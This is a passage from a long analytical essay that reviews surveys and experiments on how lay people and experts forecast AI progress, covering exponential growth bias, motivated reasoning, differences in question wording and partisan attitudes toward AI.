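In his second study, Meikle predicted that lay people would expect human-level AI later than experts do, but the prediction failed. Nobody can yet check predictions about the 2040s, so he used experts as the standard. He asked each of 388 participants one of two questions that other researchers had put to AI experts.

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The expert answers came from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a survey first published in 2014. The other question asked when a computer would pass a one-hour Turing test by exchanging typed messages with a person who cannot tell that it is a machine. Its expert answers came from 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI,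 meaning roughly AI as versatile as a person).

| Milestone and group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, lay people | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| High-level machine intelligence, experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Turing test, lay people | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing test, experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

Lay people gave the same date as the experts or an earlier one in every column. The difference is largest in the last column, where their dates were 20 to 25 years earlier. They disagreed with the experts more about the longest AI could take to reach these levels than about the soonest it might reach them.

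The five-year gap in the 50% dates for machine intelligence is weak evidence on its own. Meikle had no access to the experts' individual answers, so he could not test whether the gap was larger than chance would produce. The experts' date of 2045 also appears to be the midpoint of a range, since elsewhere he gives their median as "around 2040-2050". Only 170 of the 550 invited experts replied, and they did so between 2009 and 2013, before much of the progress that the lay participants could have read about by 2017. Meikle acknowledges the difference in timing, and adds that experts may dwell on the technical obstacles or, since many of them work on machine intelligence, may be too hopeful.

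However, a larger survey found the same pattern. *High-level machine intelligence* (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019) reports a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent put the chance of this by 2028 at 54%. To compare the public with AI researchers surveyed in 2016, the center fitted a curve to each person's answers for 2028, 2038 and 2068 and averaged the curves. By this method, the American public predicted a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, while the researchers predicted a 50% chance by 2061.

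The researchers had answered a stricter question, about machines that beat all humans at all tasks. The center doubted that the stricter wording explained the 35-year gap. In a 2017 pilot, it had asked a different group of Americans about AI with the intelligence of an average person, and they too gave earlier dates than the experts. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering expected a slightly longer wait than everyone else. If ignorance of technology made people underestimate AI, those respondents should have expected a shorter wait.

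### How wording changes the dates

Later surveys disagree so much that they can hardly be measuring the same belief. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes towards AI and its moral status, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans when various kinds of AI would exist. The median estimate was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

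*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports almost the reverse in Sweden. The survey covered 1,026 people between June and October 2024, and 72% of those who answered said AI would never lead to computers or robots that can do all jobs as well as humans. Only 5% chose more than 20 years, and the median among those who expected it at all was in the range of 11 to 15 years. The study's summary says respondents projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but the detailed results do not support this.

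A year later, Americans again expected powerful AI soon. In the Bryson Gillette survey, presented in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years and 49% thought superhuman AI would arrive within five.

| Survey | Respondents | What they had to date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
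| Meikle, 2017 | US volunteers | AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | Even odds by 2040 |
| Center for the Governance of AI, 2018 | US adults | Machines better than the median person at almost all economic tasks | 54% chance by 2028 |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | US adults | "Artificial general intelligence", with no definition | Median of 2 years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Swedish adults | Computers or robots that do all jobs as well as humans | 72% never; median of 11–15 years for the rest |
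| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | US adults | AI as good as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks | 49% within 2 years |

Differences in definition could explain much of the conflict. The Sentience Institute deliberately left its terms undefined to learn how people understood them. Someone who had just tried ChatGPT might reasonably have thought that a program able to discuss anything was already "general", or nearly so. The standard in the Swedish question was much higher, since a robot that does *all* jobs as well as humans has to fit pipes and look after toddlers. A respondent could expect great progress in software and still answer "never".

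The questions also led respondents in different directions. The Swedes were first asked whether AI would lead to a development, and only those who said yes then chose a date. That makes "never" an easy answer for anyone with doubts. The Future of Life Institute's respondents read a long description of expert-level AI, including that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working to build it. Before the questions on superhuman AI, they read that many researchers think it could follow within months or even weeks. They could also answer that the technology already exists, and the 49% presumably includes people who did. Very few of the institute's respondents said "never".

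One Swedish survey result suggests that many people do not have a settled timeline for AI. More respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than machines that can do every job (28%). It seems likelier that some respondents reacted to how plausible each phrase sounded, and that films have made the first one more familiar, than that they expected a superintelligence that could not do physical work.

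Experts are no less sensitive to wording. Fors Connolly and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, so most of the 69-year difference must come from how the researchers read the questions. According to the Sentience Institute, separate forecasts on the website Metaculus in December 2023 implied that superintelligence would arrive four years before AGI, because each question had its own definition.

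Differences between countries and survey years may matter as well. Researchers have not asked Americans and Swedes the same question at the same time. Until they do, the surveys are poor evidence that the public expects AI too late, as the Swedish results suggest, or too soon, as the American results suggest.

### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasts of a measured quantity at a fixed date avoid most of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast METR's time horizon at a stricter success rate of 80%. That horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts.

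| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's end-of-year forecast more than seven months early and nearly reached the forecasts of the other two groups. All three forecasts were low relative to the recent trend. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At about that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would exceed six hours by the end of December.

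The public was therefore too cautious over eight months, but the experts were nearly as cautious. The groups differ more over the longer term, where the public lags well behind. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from METR's May figure, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026. Even if growth slowed to the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The public's forecast of 2037 would then be about a decade late, the experts' 2030 about three years late, and the superforecasters' 2028 about a year late. This is the best evidence for the premise that people underestimate AI, though it depends on the trend continuing.

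However, exponential growth bias does not explain the public's date very well. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours in December adds 1.5 hours in a little over eight months. Someone who ignored compounding and expected the horizon to keep growing at that pace would predict that it reaches eight hours in the spring of 2029, eight years before the public's median date. The medians may come from different people, so they need not be fully consistent. But a gap this large suggests that many respondents expected progress to slow sharply, or had no trend in mind and chose a date that felt distant enough.

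The public also revised its views less than specialists did as news came in. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who answered both times, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, but the public's were again lower than the specialists', the reverse of what Meikle's second study found.

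In another forecast from Meikle's dissertation, the public has so far done better than an expert. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would account for 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and said "2025 or 2030". The median answer of 100 people on Mechanical Turk was 2055, which Meikle offered as an example of lay people underestimating technology. In 2026, humans still drive the overwhelming majority of those miles, so 2025 was wrong, and 2030 would require an extraordinary change in four years. The answer depends as much on how fast people replace their cars and what regulators permit as on AI, and lay people may have understood those other factors well.

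The Center for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey put the public's forecast at even odds that machines would perform almost all economically relevant tasks, many of them physical, better than the median person by 2026. That date has arrived, and no machine yet does this. This is only weak evidence against the public's forecast, since an event with a 50% chance often doesn't happen. But it does mean that the same public can underestimate progress on a software benchmark and expect machines that do almost everything too soon. Exponential growth bias would push both forecasts in the same direction.

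### What expert opinion can be a standard for

These results make expert forecasts an awkward standard for judging public error. Experts' dates are unstable. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* notes that the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A layperson who predicted 2047 in both years would have looked too hasty in 2022 and matched expert opinion in 2023. Experts have also underestimated progress where their forecasts can be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

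The experts' forecast of 2050 for AGI is also hard to compare with the Sentience Institute's two years, because the experts were given a demanding definition of AGI and the Sentience Institute's figure had none. The experts' definition required a commercially available system that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. The experts were therefore predicting what other panellists will think as well as how AI will develop. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to revise its report on an earlier question of this type, after critics objected to how it had presented the answers.

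Experts who have tested AI systems are a sound standard for what those systems can do now, and Meikle's claim that people are unaware is best supported for these current capabilities. Expert forecasts vary widely, so a person who is certain that human-level AI will never come, or will come next year, is more confident than the evidence allows. When the public and experts predict different dates, only outcomes can show which group is wrong. So far, the public has underestimated AI on some measures, overestimated it on others, and often made much the same mistake as the experts.

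## Motivated reasoning and unwelcome forecasts

People can also expect too little of AI because they dislike where its progress seems to lead. This is the fourth of the six premises, and it would hold even if everyone could estimate compound growth accurately. Someone could read METR's results correctly, expect the trend to continue, and still refuse to believe that machines will take most jobs.

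Meikle ran three experiments on this kind of refusal. In each, participants agreed less with the less pleasant version of a claim about AI, but it is much harder to show that the unpleasantness caused the lower agreement.

### What counts as motivated reasoning

Meikle takes the term "motivated reasoning" from a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished two goals people can have when they think about a question. An accuracy goal is to find the right answer, and a directional goal is to reach a particular answer. Most people have both at once. A woman waiting for a medical result wants to know the truth, but she also wants to be healthy. She engages in motivated reasoning if her wish to be healthy affects which evidence she looks for, how closely she checks it, or how much weight she gives it.

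Kunda argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they need reasons that seem sound to them. Wishes therefore influence beliefs most when the evidence is open to interpretation, a point that also appears in the University of Kansas press release. AI forecasts leave plenty of room for interpretation, as the 69-year gap between two expert forecasts of full automation shows.

*Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, a 2014 paper about ways of improving mental performance, points out that a biased person can collect sound arguments and still leave out others or weigh them wrongly. Someone who finds five good reasons why AI progress might stall, and never looks for reasons why it might not, has reasoned badly without saying anything false. The paper suggests that the bias might affect a technology's supporters as well as its opponents. For example,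 an investor in AI companies has a motive to believe forecasts of rapid progress.

Wishful thinking is simpler than motivated reasoning because it doesn't require any reasoning. A football fan who predicts a win before every match is thinking wishfully. If he reads the injury reports and dismisses only the ones about his own players, he is engaging in motivated reasoning. Meikle's experiments mostly measured whether participants agreed with a statement, not how they searched for or weighed evidence, so even a clear result could reflect wishful thinking alone.

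Optimism is broader than either. Meikle cites earlier studies that found people think they are more likely than their peers to do well financially and stay healthy, and less likely to become victims of crime. An optimist might doubt a grim forecast about AI, but would also doubt one about house prices or the weather.

### Why reasonable doubt looks the same

In the University of Kansas release, Meikle illustrates motivated reasoning by supposing that his chance of getting cancer is 40%. He might estimate only 20% because he doesn't want cancer, is reasonably healthy, and has never had it. But good health is also evidence of a lower risk. If 40% is the average for a population that includes heavy smokers, a healthy non-smoker may be right to give a lower number. So no one could tell from the 20% estimate alone whether his reasoning was motivated.

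The same problem arises whenever people hear a claim they already consider unlikely. Suppose Ana and Ben read a forecast that AI will replace most office workers within ten years. Neither works in an office or cares what happens to people who do. Both think there is a 50% chance that the forecaster is always right and a 50% chance that he is guessing, in which case he would make this forecast half the time whether or not it was true. They differ only in that, before reading the forecast, Ana thought there was a 50% chance of this happening and Ben thought there was a 5% chance.

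Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the following results:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI replaces most office workers, before the forecast | 50% | 5% |
| The same chance, after the forecast | 75% | 14% |
| Chance that the forecaster is reliable, after the forecast | 50% | 9% |

Ben's low opinion of the forecaster is reasonable. Before he read the forecast, he thought there was a 2.5% chance that the forecaster was reliable and would predict this outcome (50% of 5%), and a 25% chance that the forecaster was guessing and would predict it (50% of 50%). Now that he has read it, he should think the forecaster is ten times as likely to be guessing as to be reliable. Someone in denial would also reject an alarming forecast and dismiss the person who made it, but Ben has no motive to do either.

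Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised this objection in 2020 against much of the research on motivated reasoning about politics. As Lilley and Wheaton (2024) explain in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, unwelcome information also tends to be far from what people already believe, and giving such information little weight can be rational. Finding that people distrust unwelcome news therefore does not by itself show that their wishes caused the distrust.

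A study of AI forecasts therefore needs to separate how bad a forecast is from how probable it is. Meikle's experiments only partly do this.

### Computers, humans and chimpanzees

In his fourth study, Meikle tried to separate the two by having participants supply the premises of the forecast themselves. He recruited 802 people and asked half to compare computers with humans and half to compare computers with chimpanzees. He defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. Participants first chose which side was more intelligent today, and whether by a factor of a hundred, a thousand or a million. They then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% and 250%.

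The survey used these two answers to calculate how intelligent computers would be relative to humans in 50 years. For example, a participant might have said that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improve by 50% a year. She then learned that, by her own figures, computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans, and rated her agreement with that conclusion from 1 to 7.

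The chimpanzee group is a useful control because exponential growth bias should make the 50-year figure surprising in both groups, but Meikle expected people to mind only if computers overtook humans. Average agreement was 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group, a statistically significant difference (p = .024).

That average includes many people whose chosen growth rate did not lead to an unwelcome forecast. About 60% of participants chose a rate of 1% or 25%. At 1% a year, computers become only 1.6 times as intelligent over 50 years, so humans who started 1,000 times ahead would still be about 600 times ahead. The 318 participants who chose 50% or more provide a better test, because at those rates computers end up ahead from any starting point on the list. In this group, agreement was 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees (p = .002). Meikle had predicted that the gap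 would be larger in this group.

If these 318 people were split evenly between the two versions, the gap among everyone else was close to zero. This fits his explanation, because people who expected slow growth were less likely to face a threatening conclusion.

However, the human and chimpanzee versions differ in more than how unwelcome the conclusion is. Many participants may have thought that computers were already more intelligent than chimpanzees, in which case the conclusion only extended an existing lead. If they also thought that humans were still ahead of computers, the conclusion about humans required computers to overtake them. A person could reasonably find that harder to believe even if they did not mind the result. Meikle does not report which starting points participants chose, so readers cannot check how often this happened. He acknowledges that some may have rejected placing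 computers, chimpanzees and humans on a single scale of intelligence.

The supposed inconsistency is also weaker than it looks, because participants chose the rate at which computers "become more intelligent each year" without saying that the rate would last for half a century.

Finally, both groups leaned slightly towards agreement on average (the midpoint of the scale is 4), even when the conclusion was that computers would far surpass humans. The computer group agreed with its conclusion less strongly than the chimpanzee group did.

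People may not mind being surpassed. In the University of Kansas release, Meikle says it doesn't bother him that a calculator can outdo him at calculations, and that he would object only if it collected his pay. On that view, people dislike particular losses, and a question about intelligence in general might not bring one to mind.

### The same future with a good or bad ending

The fifth study described the loss explicitly. Meikle asked 639 participants how much they agreed with each of four statements about technology. One group read neutral versions, such as the prediction that by 2060 computers or robots will be able to do most tasks that humans can do today. A second group read the same prediction with the good consequence that humans will have the freedom to pursue their passions. For the third group, the consequence was mass unemployment. Before rating each statement, participants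 wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it were true.

Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral statements, 4.15 for those with a good consequence and 3.66 for those with a bad one. Agreement with the last group was significantly lower than with either of the others. Meikle also measured participants' general optimism and found that it had no significant effect on their answers, so it probably does not explain the gap.

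He had predicted that people would reject the bad implications and accept the good ones. The results support the first prediction better than the second, because participants found statements with a desirable addition no more believable than neutral ones. If they had simply believed what they wanted, the promise of freedom should have raised their agreement. Perhaps it did, but the extra detail lowered it by about the same amount.

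The claim that machines will do most tasks *and* cause mass unemployment cannot be more probable than the claim that they will do most tasks, since the first is true only if the second is. An impartial participant should therefore rate the version with the bad consequence lower, or at least no higher. But the same logic applies to the good consequence, which did not reduce agreement, so it cannot fully explain the results. Another possible explanation is that the two consequences were not equally plausible. Participants may have believed that new technology usually creates jobs to replace those it destroys, and an economist with nothing at stake could have given the same answers. To rule this out, Meikle would have needed to ask how likely each consequence was if machines did come to do most tasks, or to choose consequences that impartial judges considered equally likely.

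### When faster growth also means an earlier date

In the sixth study, Meikle tested whether the two biases reinforce each other. This matters for the argument about complacency because people might underestimate growth more when they dread its results.

He divided 909 participants into six groups. All read an estimate that computers or robots would affect 50,000 of the 125 million US jobs by 2018. Half read that the machines would *help* humans do these jobs, and half that they would *replace* them. The number would then rise by 50,000 jobs, 10% or 50% each year, depending on the group. Participants spent three minutes writing about the good or bad consequences of such a world. They then rated a statement that, by a certain year, machines would help humans with essentially all jobs or replace them in those jobs. In the desirable version this led to prosperity and time for hobbies, and in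 the aversive version it led to poverty and no such freedom.

| Growth in jobs affected | Year in the statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 a year | 4516 | 3.99 |
| 10% a year | 2101 | 3.76 |
| 50% a year | 2055 | 3.63 |

Participants agreed more with the desirable future (4.09) than with the aversive one (3.48). They also agreed more when growth was slowest than when it was fastest (p ≈ .04). But the gap between desirable and aversive futures did not reliably widen as growth sped up (p = .282), so the central prediction failed. Meikle suggests that the sample may have been too small to detect such an effect, which is possible with about 150 people in each group. Still, his results provide no evidence that the two biases reinforce each other.

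An obvious alternative explanation for the difference between the desirable and aversive futures is that *helping* people with essentially all jobs is much easier than *replacing* them. A computer can help a plumber by finding the quickest route to a burst pipe, but replacing the plumber requires a machine that can fix the pipe. Even participants with no preference between the two futures should therefore have found help more believable than replacement.

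The comparison between growth rates is no easier to interpret, because the groups with faster growth were also asked about an earlier date. Someone who underestimates exponential growth will doubt that machines could reach all jobs by 2055. But someone who makes no error about compounding, and just thinks big changes take longer than that, would give the same ratings. The slowest rate also isn't exponential, since it adds the same number of jobs every year.

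The date in the fastest condition is also wrong. If 50,000 jobs grow by 50% a year from 2018, the total passes 125 million in 2038, not 2055. Reaching it in 2055 would take growth of only about 24% a year. A participant who calculated the date correctly would have found that the stated date was 17 years too late, and would have had more reason to agree with the statement.

Participants responded very little to the dates. Moving the deadline from 2055 to 4516 gave the machines almost 2,500 extra years but raised average agreement by only about a third of a point. People probably reacted mainly to the future the statement described and barely considered when it would arrive. If so, the study provides little evidence about how they extrapolate growth.

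### How large the differences are

A difference of half a point on a seven-point scale is hard to picture, so the percentages below are estimates of how often a randomly chosen person who saw the more welcome version would agree more strongly than a randomly chosen person who saw the other version. If the version made no difference, the figure would be 50%. The percentages are approximate because the calculation assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.

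| Comparison | Average agreement | Person with the more welcome version agrees more |
|---|---|---|
| Study 4, chimpanzees against humans, everybody | 4.54 against 4.29 | 54% |
| Study 4, only those who chose growth of 50% or more | 4.89 against 4.31 | 60% |
| Study 5, neutral against bad consequence | 4.16 against 3.66 | 61% |
| Study 6, desirable against aversive future | 4.09 against 3.48 | 60% |

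These effects are modest. The version participants read accounted for about 1% of the variation in their ratings in the fourth study and about 3% in the fifth and sixth. Other differences between people mattered far more. Many participants agreed with grim forecasts, and others disagreed with pleasant ones.

Even if motivated reasoning fully explained each gap, the gaps would be weak evidence that the public is complacent. Someone who rates a forecast of mass unemployment at 3.5 instead of 4 because it is unwelcome still takes it seriously. People can also worry about a catastrophe without agreeing that it is likely. Most adults in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread refusal to face unwelcome forecasts, although the poll asked about risk rather than whether the job losses would happen.

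### The two experiments in the 2024 article

The two experiments Meikle and Bonner published in 2024 may not be among the six in the dissertation. Their finding about people who had chosen the growth rate themselves resembles the fourth study's, but none of the dissertation's studies used the question quoted in the University of Kansas release, about how positive people feel about a future in which AIs equal humans.

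In the dissertation, Meikle only presumes that people would dislike being surpassed by computers, and this question could confirm it by having them rate their feelings directly. The release gives neither the answers nor the average ratings in either experiment, and does not describe how the researchers divided participants into groups. It therefore supports the general finding but does not show how large the effect was or whether the design ruled out the alternative explanations above.

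### Doubts about AI that need no motive

Some findings in newer research on attitudes to AI look defensive. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a project, begun in early 2023 soon after ChatGPT's launch, on how people react to creative work by a machine. People who want creativity to remain a human quality have a motive to think less of an AI's story. But readers may also value a story partly because a person lived through something and chose to write about it. They could then care less for the AI's version while fully accepting that AI writes well, and their ratings would not show what they expect AI to do in future.

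MIT Sloan (2025) reports a broader analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI to a human when they think it is more capable and the task does not call for personal treatment. When a task feels personal, as many medical decisions do, they tend to reject AI even if it performs better. This fits poorly with the idea that people cannot bear to see AI surpass humans, because they should then resist AI everywhere, and most of all where it performs best. The studies also concern which adviser people would choose, and a patient may prefer a human doctor while believing that the AI makes fewer mistakes.

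People can also misjudge AI simply because they use humans as a guide. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) describes an experiment that rewarded participants for correctly predicting whether AI would succeed at various tasks. Participants relied heavily on how hard the tasks seemed for humans, and so overestimated how closely difficulty for AI follows difficulty for people. Someone who does this may underestimate AI on tasks that only specialists can do and overestimate it on tasks that people find easy. They could doubt that machines will ever replace surgeons even if they have no wish to protect surgeons from competition.

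People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In a 2025 review of biases that could affect AI safety, Davies and Roy-Stang note that nobody can remember an event that wiped out humanity. People may therefore underestimate the risk of one even if they have no particular desire to avoid the subject. This is a plausible alternative to motivated reasoning, but the review is not evidence that it is correct, since Davies and Roy-Stang only propose ways in which biases might apply to AI and call for experiments to test them.

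### Experiments that could isolate the motive

Meikle varied the forecasts and assumed that people wanted some of them to be false. A cleaner experiment would keep the forecast the same and vary what people want.

Lilley and Wheaton asked people in advance how much a fact would change their minds. They surveyed 2,000 Americans about contested political questions. For each question, one group gave its opinion without any new information. A second group gave its opinion after learning a relevant fact, such as NASA's finding that 19 of the previous 20 years were the hottest on record. A third group was not told whether the fact was true, and said what it *would* think if it were.

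People in the third group said the facts would change their opinions noticeably. But those who learned that the facts were true gave much the same opinions as those who had received no information. The failure to change was greatest when the fact did not suit the person's ideology, as motivated reasoning predicts. Because Lilley and Wheaton used people's own hypothetical answers as the standard, they did not have to decide how much a reasonable person ought to change.

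However, this standard may be too high. Lilley and Wheaton suspect that people like to see themselves as open-minded, which is easy when a fact is hypothetical. Participants in the third group also saw three possible values for each fact, which may have encouraged them to give a different opinion for each value. Some of the gap could therefore come from people overstating how much they would change their minds, rather than from stubbornness once they learned the facts.

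Some participants in the third group later learned the true fact and gave their opinion again. They mostly stuck to the answer they had given hypothetically, but this consistency did not extend to a closely related question. Participants in Meikle's fourth study committed themselves to a starting point and a growth rate but never said in advance whether they would accept the conclusion. If the political results carry over to AI, such a commitment would do little to stop motivated reasoning about what follows from it.

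Another design controls for prior beliefs. As Lilley and Wheaton describe it, Thaler (2020) asked people to estimate a quantity by giving a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. He then told them it was one or the other and asked whether they believed the message. Their own estimates gave them no reason to favour either message, but they believed the politically convenient one more often.

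Researchers could use the same method for AI. They might ask people to estimate the length of the longest software task that the best system can complete half the time, then randomly tell each person that their estimate was too high or too low. If fear of rapid progress biases people's reasoning, those who fear it should be more willing to believe that their estimate was too high. METR's measurements provide a correct answer for tasks of up to 16 hours, so researchers could also reward accuracy, which none of Meikle's studies did.

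The most direct test would randomly assign which outcome participants hope for. Researchers could promise half of them $20 if an AI system passes a particular test by the end of the year, and the other half $20 if it fails. Everyone would read the same evidence and be offered a separate bonus for an accurate forecast. The two groups would have the same beliefs on average before they learned which outcome would pay them, so a difference in their forecasts could only come from what they stood to gain. People care far more about their careers and lives than about $20, so finding no difference would not rule out motivated reasoning about either. But if people's forecasts shifted toward the outcome that paid them $20, it would be reasonable to suspect a similar bias when they had far more to lose.

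## Party loyalty and personal stakes

The fourth premise is that people would rather hear that AI is harmless, but their preference depends on what they stand to lose. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators has a motive to believe that AI is dangerous, because a frightened public might restrict the technology. Motivated reasoning could produce alarm as well as complacency, and a national poll would combine the two.

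### Loyalty to a group and dislike of a remedy

The legal scholar Dan Kahan described identity-protective reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in a way that keeps their views in line with those of a group that matters to them. A Republican councillor in a small town, for example, might read that AI agents have hacked a company. Her opinion has no effect on how dangerous AI is, but if her friends see AI safety as a Democratic cause, they might think less of her for sounding worried. That gives her a reason to look for flaws in the story. A Democratic councillor might have a similar social reason to believe it.

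Campbell and Kay (2014) described solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy. The owner of a small software firm who hates paperwork may find warnings about AI unconvincing if they come with a demand for government licences. He might take the same warnings more seriously if they came with proposed tax breaks for safer systems. Liking a remedy can also bias people towards believing in the problem. Someone who has wanted to break up the big technology companies for years may be too quick to believe that their products threaten humanity.

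President Trump's posts of September 2026 could encourage both kinds of reasoning. indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes one that blames the "hoax" on the "Radical Left", which associates worry about AI with Republicans' opponents. According to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* (2026), he also asked why AI firms wanted regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". But someone who sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary should also oppose an expensive remedy for it, so the posts do not show that dislike of regulation led to disbelief in the danger. Researchers would have to give everyone the same evidence of danger and vary the proposed remedy to show that.

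### How attitudes distort the reading of results

Meikle's experiments on unwelcome forecasts asked for opinions, so no answer could be marked wrong. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave German adults figures with only one correct reading. They ran two experiments, with 1,692 and 2,464 people from an online panel, on three uses of AI: processing applications for residents' parking permits, driving cars, and predicting whether prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release.

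Participants saw the results of an invented evaluation and had to say which of two options performed better. One version of the parking question looked like this, without the last column:

| Who processed the applications | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The clerks had more satisfied applicants, but a higher proportion of the AI's applicants were satisfied, so the AI did better. Other participants saw the numbers swapped, so the right answer was the clerks. A comparison group saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". All participants had first answered questions about their attitude to AI, such as whether they found it exciting or sinister, and about whether the government should regulate it more strictly.

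People's attitudes to AI made a large difference to their answers when the table mentioned AI, but none when the labels were neutral. In the parking case, people were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to answer correctly if the right answer strongly suited their attitude, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly conflicted with it. The results for self-driving cars were similar. For predictions about prisoners, an unwelcome answer reduced accuracy but a welcome one did not improve it.

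Views on regulation had much less influence. They hardly mattered for parking permits, and Hemesath and Tepe advise caution about the slight effect they found for cars. They found a clear effect only in the prison case, of up to 15 points, when the right answer conflicted with what people wanted from the government. But they measured these views with a single question, because the answers to the set of questions it came from were barely related to each other. Another question from the set gave stronger effects, so views on regulation may matter more than the main results suggest.

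Some of the distortion may come from guesswork and prior beliefs rather than from motive. In the parking experiment, only 52% of answers were correct, which is close to chance. People who cannot work out the table have to guess, and they will naturally guess that the option they already believe is better performed better. The attitude questions also covered beliefs about AI's performance, including whether it makes errors, so they did not measure only wishes. Hemesath and Tepe add that people may treat such a table as a claim from some source, which would make some of their doubt reasonable. They suggest testing how much the source matters by attributing the data to either an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank.

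The experiment is still better evidence than Meikle's that attitudes affect how people interpret information about AI. It gives less support to the argument about complacency, because enthusiasts misread results that favoured humans and sceptics misread results that favoured AI. A sceptic who overestimates how often self-driving cars crash underestimates AI but worries more about it.

### Before AI was a party issue

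For a long time, AI did not divide voters as climate change has, though it should have if identity shapes opinions about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why with a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is published in advance). They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They released the results in March 2026 as a discussion paper, a format that often precedes peer review.

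Participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, each matching one of the statements.

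| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The statements changed what people wanted from politicians in the expected direction, but none of them made people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, while the balanced statement reduced support for the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which is too broad, since the pessimistic statement had no such effect. Signing is also a weak measure, because only about 3% of participants signed on the website and the researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read. Of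 those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Participants also moved towards the view they had not held, which fits poorly with the idea that people reject unwelcome arguments. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because people who are already worried about jobs have less room to become more worried. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology.

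Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties avoided AI because extreme positions would gain them little and because nobody knew who the winners and losers would be. This is plausible, though they did not test how parties decide. The statements came from an invented politician, so participants had no existing loyalty to him. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again around the turn of the year, they found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups.

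### How the parties moved apart

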